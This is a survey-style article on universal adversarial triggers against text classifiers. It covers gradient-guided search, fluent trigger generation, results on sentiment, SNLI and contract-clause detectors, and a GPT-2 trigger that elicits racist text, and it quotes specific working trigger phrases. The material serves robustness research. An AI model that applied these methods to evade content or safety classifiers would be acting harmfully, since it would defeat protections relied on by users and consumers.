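# Universal adversarial attacks on text classifiers and the defences against them

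## Text classifiers and the attacks made on them

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, called labels. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort news stories by topic or tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A universal adversarial attack is one fixed change, usually a few added words, that makes a classifier mislabel almost any text. Work on these attacks goes back to 2019. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, put the words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of favourable film reviews, and a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%.

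### From words to a label

One of the attacked reviews begins "Visually imaginative, thematically instructive and thoroughly delightful". A classifier first splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The classifier in Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) uses 300 numbers for each word, derived from 100 billion words of Google News. Words that occur in similar surroundings have similar numbers, but their meanings can differ. Kim found that the closest word to "bad" was "good" until further training on film reviews replaced it with "terrible". For this reason, programs that pick synonyms by closeness of embedding often use embeddings adjusted to push opposites apart.

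Kim's model is a convolutional neural network, or CNN. It slides a set of filters along the text, each covering a window of three, four or five words. For a window of *h* words starting at position *i*, a filter computes

$$c_i = f(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

where **x** is the embeddings of those words strung together, **w** is the filter's weights, *b* is a constant and *f* is a simple non-linear function. One filter might give a high value for "and thoroughly delightful". The network keeps only the highest value that each filter reaches anywhere in the review, so 300 filters reduce a text of any length to 300 numbers. A final layer combines these into one score *z* per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

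$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the review scores 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The probabilities are then about 95% and 5%, and the output is "positive". Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on continuous numbers, so anyone who has the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) can calculate its gradients. These show how the output would change if an embedding changed slightly. Many attacks use gradients to decide which words to try.

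Two other designs recur in the experiments. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes the text word by word, updating a running state from which the last layer computes the label. *BERT* (2018), by Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google, describes the second design, a model of the same name in which each token's representation depends on the tokens on both sides of it. They trained it to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, and users then adapt it to a particular task with labelled examples. BERT was among the strongest classifiers available when the early attack papers appeared, but its smaller version has 110 million parameters, far fewer than the language models of 2026, so results from those years show what worked on models of that size.

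The same few datasets also recur. MR contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, SST, extends MR with five grades from very negative to very positive, and has a two-label version without the neutral reviews. SNLI contains 570,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. AG News contains news items on four topics: world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology.

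### The true label has to survive

*Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, by Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, defines an adversarial example as an altered text that the classifier assigns to a different class from the original, even though a human observer sees both as belonging to the same class. Changing "delightful" to "dreadful" would not meet this definition if it flipped a sentiment classifier's answer, because the new answer would be right. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a chosen one. When there are only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same.

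Attacks on images can easily satisfy the human side of the definition, because an attacker can alter pixels by amounts too small to see. Any change of wording is visible, so Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed explicit constraints. Depending on its purpose, an attack may have to preserve meaning, keep the grammar intact, change few characters or avoid arousing suspicion. Preserving meaning usually preserves the correct label, but they point out that if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the label.

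Input-specific attacks search for a successful change to each text separately, and two of them, TextFooler and PWWS, serve as standard tests. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranks the words in a text by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output. It then replaces words with synonyms, starting with the most influential, until the predicted label changes. On MR reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about a sixth of the words. PWWS, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from WordNet. It orders the replacements by combining each word's influence with how much its substitute lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

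Some of those words were not really synonyms. Morris and colleagues reproduce an example in which "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning, and the average was 3.28, below their minimum of 4. When they tightened the similarity requirements and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%.

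In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 participants judged texts from nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers and gave 28% of the altered texts a label other than the original one. Participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for roughly 17 points. People labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which is statistically no different from the rate for unaltered text, compared with 74.8% for PWWS and 55.4% for the two worst attacks. TextFooler's result is more compatible with the findings of Morris and colleagues than it first appears, since a swap can garble what a review says without changing whether it is positive or negative. Still, because some altered texts no longer carry their original label for human readers, published success rates for synonym attacks are best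 read as upper limits.

### One change for every text

A universal attack replaces all these separate searches with a single one. The idea comes from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one pattern *v* that they could add to any image *x* and thereby change the label *k(x)* that a network gives it. They required

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

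The pattern must be small (size at most ξ) and must change the label of all but a fraction δ of natural images. One set of tests let each pixel value change by at most 10, in images whose values reach about 250. These patterns changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of new images on six well-known networks. A pattern made for one network also worked on the others, but less reliably.

Adding a faint pattern to an image has no direct equivalent in text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and texts differ in length. In 2019 Behjati and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the image result, got round this by adjusting embeddings and then moving to the nearest real word. This produced a universal trigger, a fixed sequence of words or tokens that causes errors when added to almost any input. Adding the single word "abandonware" to the front of AG News items lowered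 an LSTM's accuracy from 93% to 50%, on a task where guessing gives 25%. Five random words lowered it by only about 5 points, so the effect doesn't come from adding just any words. The size of the one-word effect depends heavily on the network, however. An LSTM that processes the text in both directions stayed at 89% with one word added, and it took three to bring it down to 29%.

Wallace and colleagues named these attacks "triggers" later that year and extended them to inference, question answering and text generation. They barred the search from using sentiment words such as "amazing", which would give a legitimate reason to change the label. This safeguard is harder to apply on SNLI. Placing the word "nobody" before the second sentence made a classifier label 99.43% of entailments as contradictions, but a human reader might also take "nobody" as a denial.

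### Added words and replaced words

Some attacks add words to a text and others replace words already there, and either kind can be universal or made for a single text. The least obvious combination is universal replacement, which Gao and Oates (2019) use in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*. They add the same small vector to the embedding of every token, then replace words with the neighbours nearest to the shifted embeddings. This is a universal perturbation, meaning any single change or rule that causes errors across many inputs, but it contains no trigger. Attacks that add words written for a single text go back at least to 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang attacked question-answering systems by adding a misleading sentence tailored to each passage.

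| | Adds words | Replaces existing words |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches afresh for each text** | Jia and Liang's misleading sentences | TextFooler, PWWS |
| **Uses one change for all texts** | "abandonware", "zoning tapping fiennes" | The shared vector of Gao and Oates |

A trigger leaves the review's own words unchanged, so a person will nearly always give the original label, and the doubts about synonym attacks mostly don't apply. But the trigger stands out, and according to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), simple heuristics easily detect nonsense such as "zoning tapping fiennes". Replacing words adds no such phrase to detect, but each replacement risks changing the review's meaning.

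A defence against word replacement may not work against inserted phrases, and vice versa. One that maps synonyms to a common code can undo the change from "delightful" to "pleasing", but it can't undo the insertion of a nonsense phrase at the front of a text, because the phrase didn't replace any word. A filter for out-of-place phrases will find little in a text where two words have been swapped for well-chosen synonyms. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, found that replacement was the most common type of change in the attack literature. A defence can therefore have succeeded in many tests against synonym swaps but hardly have been tested against triggers.

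### What universality saves the attacker

TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries to BERT for each of the MR reviews, which are about 20 words long, and 4,403 for each of the news articles, which average 885 words. At that rate, getting 10,000 short reviews past a classifier would take about 1.7 million queries. A universal trigger needs no further queries for each review, because the attacker does the whole search beforehand and then only has to paste in a few words.

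It also follows that the attacker needs no access to the classifier at the time of use. Wallace and colleagues stress a social consequence: whoever finds a trigger can publish it, and people with no technical skill can then use it. (A published trigger is equally available to the defender, who can block that exact phrase.)

Finding the trigger is more demanding. Wallace and colleagues assumed white-box access, in which the attacker can see the model's parameters and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's answers. TextFooler, for example, is a black-box attack that uses the confidence scores returned with each label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes a common way to attack a black-box model, which is to query it many times, train a substitute on its answers and attack the substitute.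 This depends on transfer, the success of an attack on models or inputs for which it was not optimised. Wallace and colleagues found the trigger "nobody" using the gradients of two SNLI models. It cut the accuracy of a third model, which they had not used in the search, from 91% to 0.5% on entailment pairs.

### Measuring the damage

Most experiments use three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked inputs that it still labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs labelled correctly before the attack that the classifier mislabels after it.

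It is easy to take the last two for mirror images of each other. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack turns 600 of those 900 into errors. Clean accuracy is 90% and accuracy under attack is 30%, but the success rate is 600 out of 900, or 67%. Now take a weaker classifier that starts with 600 correct and also ends with 300. Its accuracy under attack is the same 30%, while the success rate against it is only 50%. As long as the attack turns no wrong answers into right ones,

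$$\text{attack success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

By this formula, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR is about 87%. Universal triggers can break the assumption because the attacker adds them to every text, including those the classifier already misclassified. A trigger that pushes every prediction towards "negative" will correct the predictions for some negative reviews that the classifier had labelled positive.

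Papers do not always use the terms the same way. Image researchers usually report a fooling ratio, which *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) defines as the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. In their question-answering tests, Wallace and colleagues count a success only when the system returns the exact answer they chose.

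The choice of test inputs matters just as much. The fall to 29.1% under "zoning tapping fiennes" is for positive reviews alone. Without the trigger, the same classifier labelled 86.6% of negative reviews correctly, and a trigger that pushes towards "negative" should not lower that figure, so accuracy under attack on an even mixture would be around 58%. The 50% that Behjati and colleagues report for "abandonware" covers all four AG News topics together.

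## Searching for words that fool a classifier on any input

A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word triggers, too many to test each one on many reviews. Wallace and colleagues found "zoning tapping fiennes" with a search that starts from filler words, uses the classifier's gradients to pick out promising replacements and tests only those.

### The quantity to minimise

The attacker first chooses the wrong label to aim for ("legitimate", say, for a fake news article), the number of words in the trigger, and whether they go before or after the text. To make positive reviews come out as negative, the attacker collects positive reviews and looks for the trigger that solves

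$$\underset{\mathbf{t}_{adv}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(\mathbf{t}_{adv};\mathbf{t}))\big]$$

Here **t** is a text from the collection 𝒯, **t**<sub>adv</sub> is the trigger, and the semicolon joins the two. The classifier is *f* and the target label, "negative", is ỹ. The loss ℒ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that *f* assigns to ỹ. If a trigger raises that probability from 5% to 90%, the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.1.

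The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all the texts. Taking this average makes the attack universal, because a word that flips the prediction for one review and does nothing to the rest barely changes the average. Even a strong trigger fails on some reviews, since the average can be low without every attack succeeding.

Wallace and colleagues ran the search on one part of each dataset and measured accuracy on a separate part. This attack requires some suitable sample texts, but later attacks don't.

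The search starts from the trigger "the the the", which is neutral because the words carry no opinion about a film. Wallace and colleagues also tried starting from the word nearest the centre of all the embeddings and from several random triggers, and the final losses were similar each time. They concluded that a model has many effective triggers. If so, a defender can't rely on blocking one known phrase.

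### Estimating the effect of every word at once

The attacker puts "the the the" in front of each review in a batch, runs the classifier and computes the loss for each review. A backward pass then gives the gradient of each loss with respect to each trigger word's embedding. The attacker averages these gradients over the batch to get one gradient **g** for each of the three positions.

Suppose the word now in a position has embedding **e** and a possible replacement has embedding **e′**. The estimated change in the loss is

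$$(\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e})\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

This first-order approximation treats the loss as a straight slope and extends that slope from the old word to the new one. The attacker wants the loss to fall, so the most negative score is best. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) point out in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* that the term **e**·**g** is the same for every candidate, so **e′**·**g** alone determines the ranking. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes one short multiplication per word, which took less computation than running the model once for all the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked.

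The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it for input-specific attacks, mostly on single characters. In one example, changing "a mood of optimism" to "a mooP of optimism" at the end of a news item about South Africa moved the classifier from "world", at 57% confidence, to "science and technology", at 95%. Finding the exact effect of every possible change would require running the classifier once for each, but HotFlip estimates all the effects with one forward pass and one backward pass.

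HotFlip did much less damage with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on Kim's CNN, allowing a replacement only if it had a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and leaving very common words unchanged. One or two replacements per review fooled the classifier on 41 SST reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. A trigger replaces no words, so it doesn't have to preserve any word's meaning, and the search can choose from almost the whole vocabulary. This probably explains much of the gap between 2% and the results for triggers.

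### One step with numbers

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the current word is "the", with embedding (0.1, 0.2), and the averaged gradient is (−1, 0.5). Increasing the embedding's first number should therefore lower the loss, and increasing the second should raise it. The vocabulary has three other words, A, B and C.

| Word | Embedding | Change from "the" | Score |
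|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, −0.1) | −0.80 − 0.05 = −0.85 |
| B | (0.3, −0.6) | (0.2, −0.8) | −0.20 − 0.40 = −0.60 |
| C | (−0.4, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.3) | 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 |

Word A has the best score, and C would make things worse for the attacker. But the slope is exact only for tiny changes, and both A and B are about 0.8 away from "the", a distance over which the loss can curve.

Suppose the loss curves upwards in the first coordinate, so that its true change is the score plus the square of the change in that coordinate. This gives −0.85 + 0.64 = −0.21 for A and −0.60 + 0.04 = −0.56 for B, so B is the better choice. Nearly all of A's score came from one long move in the first coordinate, where the curvature cancels most of the benefit. B moves mainly in the second coordinate, where the loss doesn't curve.

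A network's gradient can also change suddenly as its input changes. In Kim's CNN, each filter passes on only its highest value in the whole text. A new trigger word may leave that value as it was, or it may produce a new highest value and change the output abruptly. The gradient at the old word can't be used to tell which will happen.

Measurements on real models suggest that the errors are large. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) uses the same estimate to alter training texts so that models learn nothing useful from them. In one measurement on an LSTM trained on SST, the loss fell from 0.4457 to 0.0782, about 300 times the estimated fall of 0.0012. In another, the estimate was too small by a factor of 11. The direction was right both times. Being wrong by the same factor every time would not change the ranking of candidates, but errors that vary this much could easily put the wrong word first.

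Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, checked the ranking by attacking dense retrievers, which are search systems that match queries to passages by comparing embeddings. The replacement with the best score was the best one only 9% of the time, and the best one was among the ten highest-ranked 58% of the time. The percentages may differ for classifiers, but an attacker should still use the scores to draw up a shortlist and then test every replacement on it.

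### Testing the shortlist

Wallace and colleagues do this with a beam search. Starting at the first position in the trigger, they try each of the *k* words with the best scores and run the classifier on the batch to get the true loss. They keep the best few versions of the trigger (the number kept is the beam size) and repeat the procedure for each of them at the second position, and so on to the end of the trigger. Then they compute new gradients on another batch and repeat the whole search until the words stop changing.

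For sentiment they tested 20 candidates per position and kept only the best trigger (a beam size of 1). One pass over three positions takes 60 tests, compared with 60,000 for trying every word in a 20,000-word vocabulary at each position. On SNLI they tested 40 candidates with the same beam size. Larger beams improved classification little or not at all, but helped a great deal with question answering. Testing more candidates greatly improved the results. Wallace, Stern and Song, who later used the same method against translation systems, tested 50 per position and call a shortlist of at least 10 critical.

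*Universal Adversarial Triggers* partly separates the effect of the gradients from the effect of testing candidates, because its experiments include a search that draws candidates at random and selects among them by their true loss. On SST, this random search reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews to 11.3%, surprisingly close to the 8.6% reached by the gradient search of Wallace and colleagues. The gap was wider on negative reviews, where accuracy fell to 20.3% with the random search and 9.3% with the gradient search.

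However, these searches were allowed to use sentiment words, and the random search produced "pointless sooooo lifeless". English has many insults for films, so a random draw will often contain one. When sentiment words are barred, as they were for "zoning tapping fiennes", fewer words are effective and the gradients probably matter more. Even with insults allowed, searching worked better than the obvious choice, "bad bad bad", which left accuracy at 37.8%.

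### Stepping through the embedding space

Behjati and colleagues had used gradients differently. Their search starts with random words and moves each word's embedding a step in the direction given by the gradient. The new point usually doesn't correspond to a word, so the search replaces it with the nearest real word by cosine similarity (the closeness of two embeddings in direction), which is called projection. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen label.

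The length of the step matters a lot, as the example with A, B and C shows. A step of 0.1 times the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss, goes from (0.1, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.15). The nearest word by Euclidean distance is still "the", so nothing changes, and the same is true of any step below about 0.38. A step of 1 goes to (1.1, −0.3), where the nearest word is A, so the search adopts A without checking whether B would have been better. Behjati and colleagues chose a step of 1 as suitable for moving between words.

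This method found "abandonware", the single word that cut the LSTM's accuracy on AG News to 50%. Two words cut it to 30% and three to 25%, the level of guessing, because the network then classified nearly everything as science and technology. That topic was also the easiest target. One word chosen to push items towards it left accuracy at 56%, while one word chosen to push them towards business left it at 85%. Behjati and colleagues attribute this to technical terms that rarely occur in other kinds of news.

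The word's position also mattered. The well-known drop from 93% to 50% came from putting one word at the beginning of each item for the plain LSTM. One word at the end left accuracy at 89%, and one in the middle left it at 92%. This is a little surprising, since this LSTM processes text from left to right and the last words are the most recent input to its state. For the bidirectional LSTM, one word did more damage at the end (82%) than at the beginning (89%). With ten words, the plain LSTM fell to 25% wherever they were placed. The weakness is general even though the 50% figure is specific to one network and one position, because every network tested fell below 30% with three words at the beginning.

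Wallace and colleagues also tried projection, using ordinary distance instead of cosine similarity, but chose the linear approximation for all their experiments because it converged faster. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* reports a similar comparison. Projection lowered accuracy on positive SST reviews from 91.0% to 68.0%, while the linear method lowered it to 8.6%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 39.0% with projection and to 9.3% with the linear method. The projection in these tests took small steps, which are the most likely to end at the word where they began, so the comparison may understate how well Behjati and colleagues' method works. Still, the linear method has a built-in advantage because it ranks every word in the vocabulary, however far away, and then tests the best.

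### Results on film reviews

Wallace and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM sentiment classifier that had 86.4% accuracy on the two-label version of SST. They used a published list to exclude sentiment words from the search. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive reviews cut accuracy on those reviews to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to negative reviews cut accuracy on those from 86.6% to 23.6%.

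The second trigger shows that a list of barred sentiment words can miss words that are merely associated with one label in the training data. "Comedy" names a genre and expresses no opinion, but *Universal Adversarial Triggers* lists it with "good" and "funny" as the three most frequent words in positive SST reviews, excluding very common words. "Zoning" and "tapping" are harder to explain this way.

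Longer triggers do more damage. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with one word, 29% with three and 13% with ten, so the first word did more damage than the other nine combined. An attacker who uses only one or two words to avoid notice therefore keeps a good part of the attack's power. None of these phrases would pass for English. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) later designed a search for phrases that might.

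A second classifier used ELMo, which computes each word's embedding from the sentence around it, so the attacker has no fixed list of word embeddings to score. Wallace and colleagues instead searched over characters, whose embeddings in ELMo don't depend on context, and built a single "word" of four characters. Putting "u^{b" in front of positive reviews lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" had about the same effect on negative ones. A spelling checker would catch either string, but the result shows that context-dependent embeddings, a recent improvement in 2019, did not by themselves stop universal attacks.

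### Results on pairs of sentences

On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues found several more words that work like "nobody" in front of the second sentence. Their search averaged the gradients of ESIM and Decomposable Attention, which favoured words that worked on both models. The third model, a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo embeddings, contributed no gradients. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the five most effective words for each correct label.

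| Correct label | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | The same with ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

On entailment pairs, any one of the words "nobody", "never", "sad", "scared" and "championship" reduced all three models' accuracy to below 2%. Accuracy fell far less on contradiction pairs, where the most damaging word, "joyously", reduced the held-out model's accuracy to 61%.

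Leaving the third model out of the search gave it little protection. It lost more accuracy than the other two models on contradiction pairs and slightly more on entailment pairs. On neutral pairs it lost about as much as Decomposable Attention and clearly less than ESIM. However, it shared its design with Decomposable Attention and its training data with both models, so the triggers only had to transfer to a similar model. The triggers also work partly because of regularities in how people wrote the SNLI sentences, and a classifier trained on other data might not share this weakness.

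Some of the changed labels may also be correct. A reader may take "nobody" as a denial, and one could argue that "championship", which made Decomposable Attention label 98.4% of the entailments as neutral, adds something the first sentence doesn't support. A sentence with a stray noun at the front has no settled meaning, so the near-zero accuracies on SNLI are weaker evidence of error than the drops in accuracy on film reviews, where adding "zoning tapping fiennes" clearly doesn't make an enthusiastic review negative.

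### The same search on other tasks

The loss function is the only part of the method that depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues attacked a question-answering system that selects its answer from the words of a passage. For questions beginning with "where", they fixed the answer "new york" inside a ten-token phrase, used the search to choose the tokens around it, and put the phrase before every passage. The system then answered exactly "new york" to 46.7% of these questions. Adding only the words "new york" achieved 16.9%, so most of the effect came from the surrounding tokens. When "los angeles" replaced "new york" in the same phrase, without a new search, the success rate was 49.2%.

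They also attacked GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, by searching for a trigger that raised the probability of racist statements. A six-token nonsense trigger, optimised on the 117-million-parameter version, made that version produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger did so in 58 of 100 samples from the 345-million-parameter version.

Translation systems are also vulnerable. Wallace, Stern and Song attacked commercial translators without seeing their gradients. They trained imitation models on the translators' output, then searched for triggers on the imitations. Their trigger for Systran was the German word "Siehe" ("see") repeated seven times. They compared Systran's German translations with and without the trigger using BLEU, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 100. The score was 5.5, compared with about 60 when they added seven random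 tokens instead.

### A detector of unfair contract terms

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that detect unfair clauses in online terms of service, where companies have more to gain by fooling a classifier than anyone does on research benchmarks such as film reviews and SNLI. Few users read these long terms, and researchers have built programs to warn consumers about unfair clauses. A company that wants to keep such a clause has a motive to word it so that the program misses it.

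Their data came from CLAUDETTE, a public collection of 100 online contracts with 20,417 clauses, which legal experts had labelled fair or unfair. About one clause in nine or ten is unfair. Xu and colleagues split the collection by contract, so that no document contributed clauses to both training and testing. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to detect unfair clauses, then used Wallace and colleagues' search method to find triggers that would make it label unfair clauses as fair. They varied the trigger's length and its position in the clause. The table gives the detector's percentage accuracy on unfair clauses for triggers without word fragments. Before the attack, accuracy was 80.1%.

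| Length of trigger | At the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 58.4 | 60.8 | 62.9 |
| 5 tokens | 37.1 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| 8 tokens | 13.9 | 19.7 | 22.6 |

Length mattered much more than position. Adding the three words "witness should testify" at the beginning lowered the detector's accuracy by about 22 points, much less than three words lowered the sentiment classifier's. Eight tokens ("testimony allows contracts opposing person tuber testify where") lowered the detector's accuracy by 66 points. Xu and colleagues could not push accuracy as close to zero as Wallace and colleagues had, and they suggest that the small, unbalanced dataset may be the reason. The stronger model may also have limited the drop, but the experiment had no weaker one for comparison.

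The paper gives the 80.1% as both accuracy and an F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms. The exact size of the falls is therefore uncertain, but a drop to 13.9% is large by either measure. The attack also worked in reverse, with eight tokens reducing accuracy on fair clauses from 97.7% to 9.0%.

When the search could also use fragments of words and the special markers that BERT places between sentences, it did slightly more damage, down to 12.8% with eight tokens. But people noticed these triggers more easily. Xu and colleagues showed 19 acquaintances four sentences at a time and asked which one had been altered. Participants were on average 19% faster and 21% more accurate when the triggers could include fragments and markers. The group is too small for those percentages to be reliable, but several participants mentioned that apparent spelling mistakes stood out in a legal text.

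The participants did not judge whether the altered clauses were still unfair. This is a gap because several triggers contain words such as "unless" and "must", which can change what a contract obliges people to do. A company would also risk questions from customers and courts about a clause containing "tuber testify", whereas a spammer loses nothing by sending nonsense.

A company might not need the detector's gradients, only its training data, which anyone can download. Xu and colleagues found the words most strongly associated with fair clauses in that data and used the top eight, including "payment", "license" and "rights", as a trigger. This lowered accuracy on unfair clauses from 80% to about 60%, roughly what the gradient search achieved with three tokens.

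## Natural-sounding triggers and universal changes to existing words

Nonsense triggers are easy to spot, even for a program that only checks how common each word is. Song and colleagues found that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14 in SST, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. If such a simple filter stops the attack, the large drops in accuracy that these triggers cause matter much less in practice.

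The objection still applies to new attacks. The search in *FlipJev* (2026) needs only ten sample documents and no gradients, and its best suffix changed the decision on half of the held-out documents. But that suffix is 14 tokens long and ends "is below subject answered false is accurate". Some researchers have responded by looking for triggers that read like English, while others have dropped triggers and looked for a universal way to change the words already in a text.

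### Searching among fluent phrases

Wallace and colleagues choose each word only for its effect on the classifier, so the words need not fit together. Song and colleagues instead search among the outputs of a text-generating model, an adversarially regularised autoencoder (ARAE), trained on a corpus of a billion words. Its encoder compresses a sentence into a list of numbers, the latent vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into a sentence. Another network, the generator, learns to turn random noise into latent vectors that resemble those of real sentences. Passing noise through the generator and then the decoder therefore usually produces a phrase close to English.

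The attacker adjusts the noise **n** and leaves the choice of words to the decoder. At each step, the attacker puts the resulting phrase in front of a batch of reviews, computes the classifier's loss on the correct labels and traces the gradient back to **n**. (The decoder picks its words by a form of random sampling that lets gradients through.) The update is

$$\mathbf{n}_{i+1} = \Pi\big[\mathbf{n}_i + \eta\,\nabla_{\mathbf{n}_i}\mathcal{L}\big]$$

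where η is the step size and Π pulls the vector back whenever it has moved more than 10 units from its starting point. Without this limit, the search drifts towards noise unlike any that the generator met in training, and the phrases turn into gibberish. With a much tighter limit, there are too few phrases to choose from.

Song and colleagues ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points and kept the trigger with the lowest value of *m*₁ + 0.05*m*₂. *m*₁ is accuracy under attack, and *m*₂ is GPT-2's average loss per token, which is high when the words are unlikely in that order. This final ranking made the triggers more natural and barely weakened the attack. For eight-word triggers against positive reviews, it cut the GPT-2 loss from 8.80 to 6.85, which makes each token about seven times as probable on average, and raised accuracy under attack only from 26.8% to 27.0%.

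The target was an LSTM trained on SST, and the search excluded the same sentiment words as Wallace and colleagues did. The table gives the LSTM's percentage accuracy for four ways of choosing a trigger.

| How the trigger was chosen | Positive, 3 words | Positive, 8 words | Negative, 3 words | Negative, 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 89.0 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Fluent phrases, gradient search | 43.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 8.6 |
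| Fluent phrases, best of 256 random ones | 54.5 | 43.2 | 66.8 | 39.7 |
| Any words, gradient search | 18.9 | 15.5 | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| Any words, best of 256 random ones | 49.2 | 41.6 | 32.8 | 20.1 |

Making the triggers fluent weakens the attack by 6 to 24 points, but it remains strong. The attack also worked on a BERT classifier, whose accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

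It is less clear how natural the triggers are. "Combined energy efficiency", the three-word trigger for negative reviews, is a good phrase. The eight-word triggers, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" and "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", are only partly grammatical. One online grammar checker found errors in 12.5% of the words in the fluent SST triggers and 15.6% of those from the older search, and another found 21.9% and 28.1%. These percentages are very weak evidence of a difference, because they match counts of 4 errors against 5 and 7 against 9 in six triggers totalling 32 words.

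The human study is more informative. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared fluent triggers with those from the older search. They judged the fluent trigger more natural 78% of the time when they saw the triggers alone, and 61% of the time when the triggers were attached to ordinary text. When rating single texts, they called 44% of those with a fluent trigger natural, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for unaltered text. So about half of the texts with fluent triggers still looked unnatural to people who were paid one cent per task and had little reason to read closely. Xu and colleagues object that naturalness is abstract and that people rate it differently, so they timed participants as they looked for the altered sentence.

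### Letting BERT propose the words

*Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) uses BERT to generate triggers. Because BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, it can fill in a trigger that starts as a row of blanks. At each step, the search blanks a random position and draws a new word from BERT's probabilities for that position, a procedure called Gibbs sampling. It then keeps the new word or restores the old one, depending on the classifier's loss and accuracy on a batch of reviews. This decision requires the classifier's outputs but not its gradients.

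The attack succeeded on 80.1% of positive reviews and 74.0% of negative ones against a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST. The search of Wallace and colleagues reached 89.1% and 84.3% on the same classifier. The paper claims a higher success rate for the new method, but its results show a lower one in all four comparisons. The new method scores higher only on a composite measure in which success counts for a quarter and three measures of naturalness make up the rest. The eight-word triggers of Song and colleagues, with their results expressed as success rates, reach about 70% on positive reviews and 90% on negative ones. Neither their method nor the new one is clearly stronger, though the classifiers differ.

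People preferred the BERT triggers to the older ones in 79% of judgements, and in 71% when the triggers were attached to reviews. This is a weak test of naturalness, since the trigger for positive reviews was "speedy empty constraints both on aimlessly".

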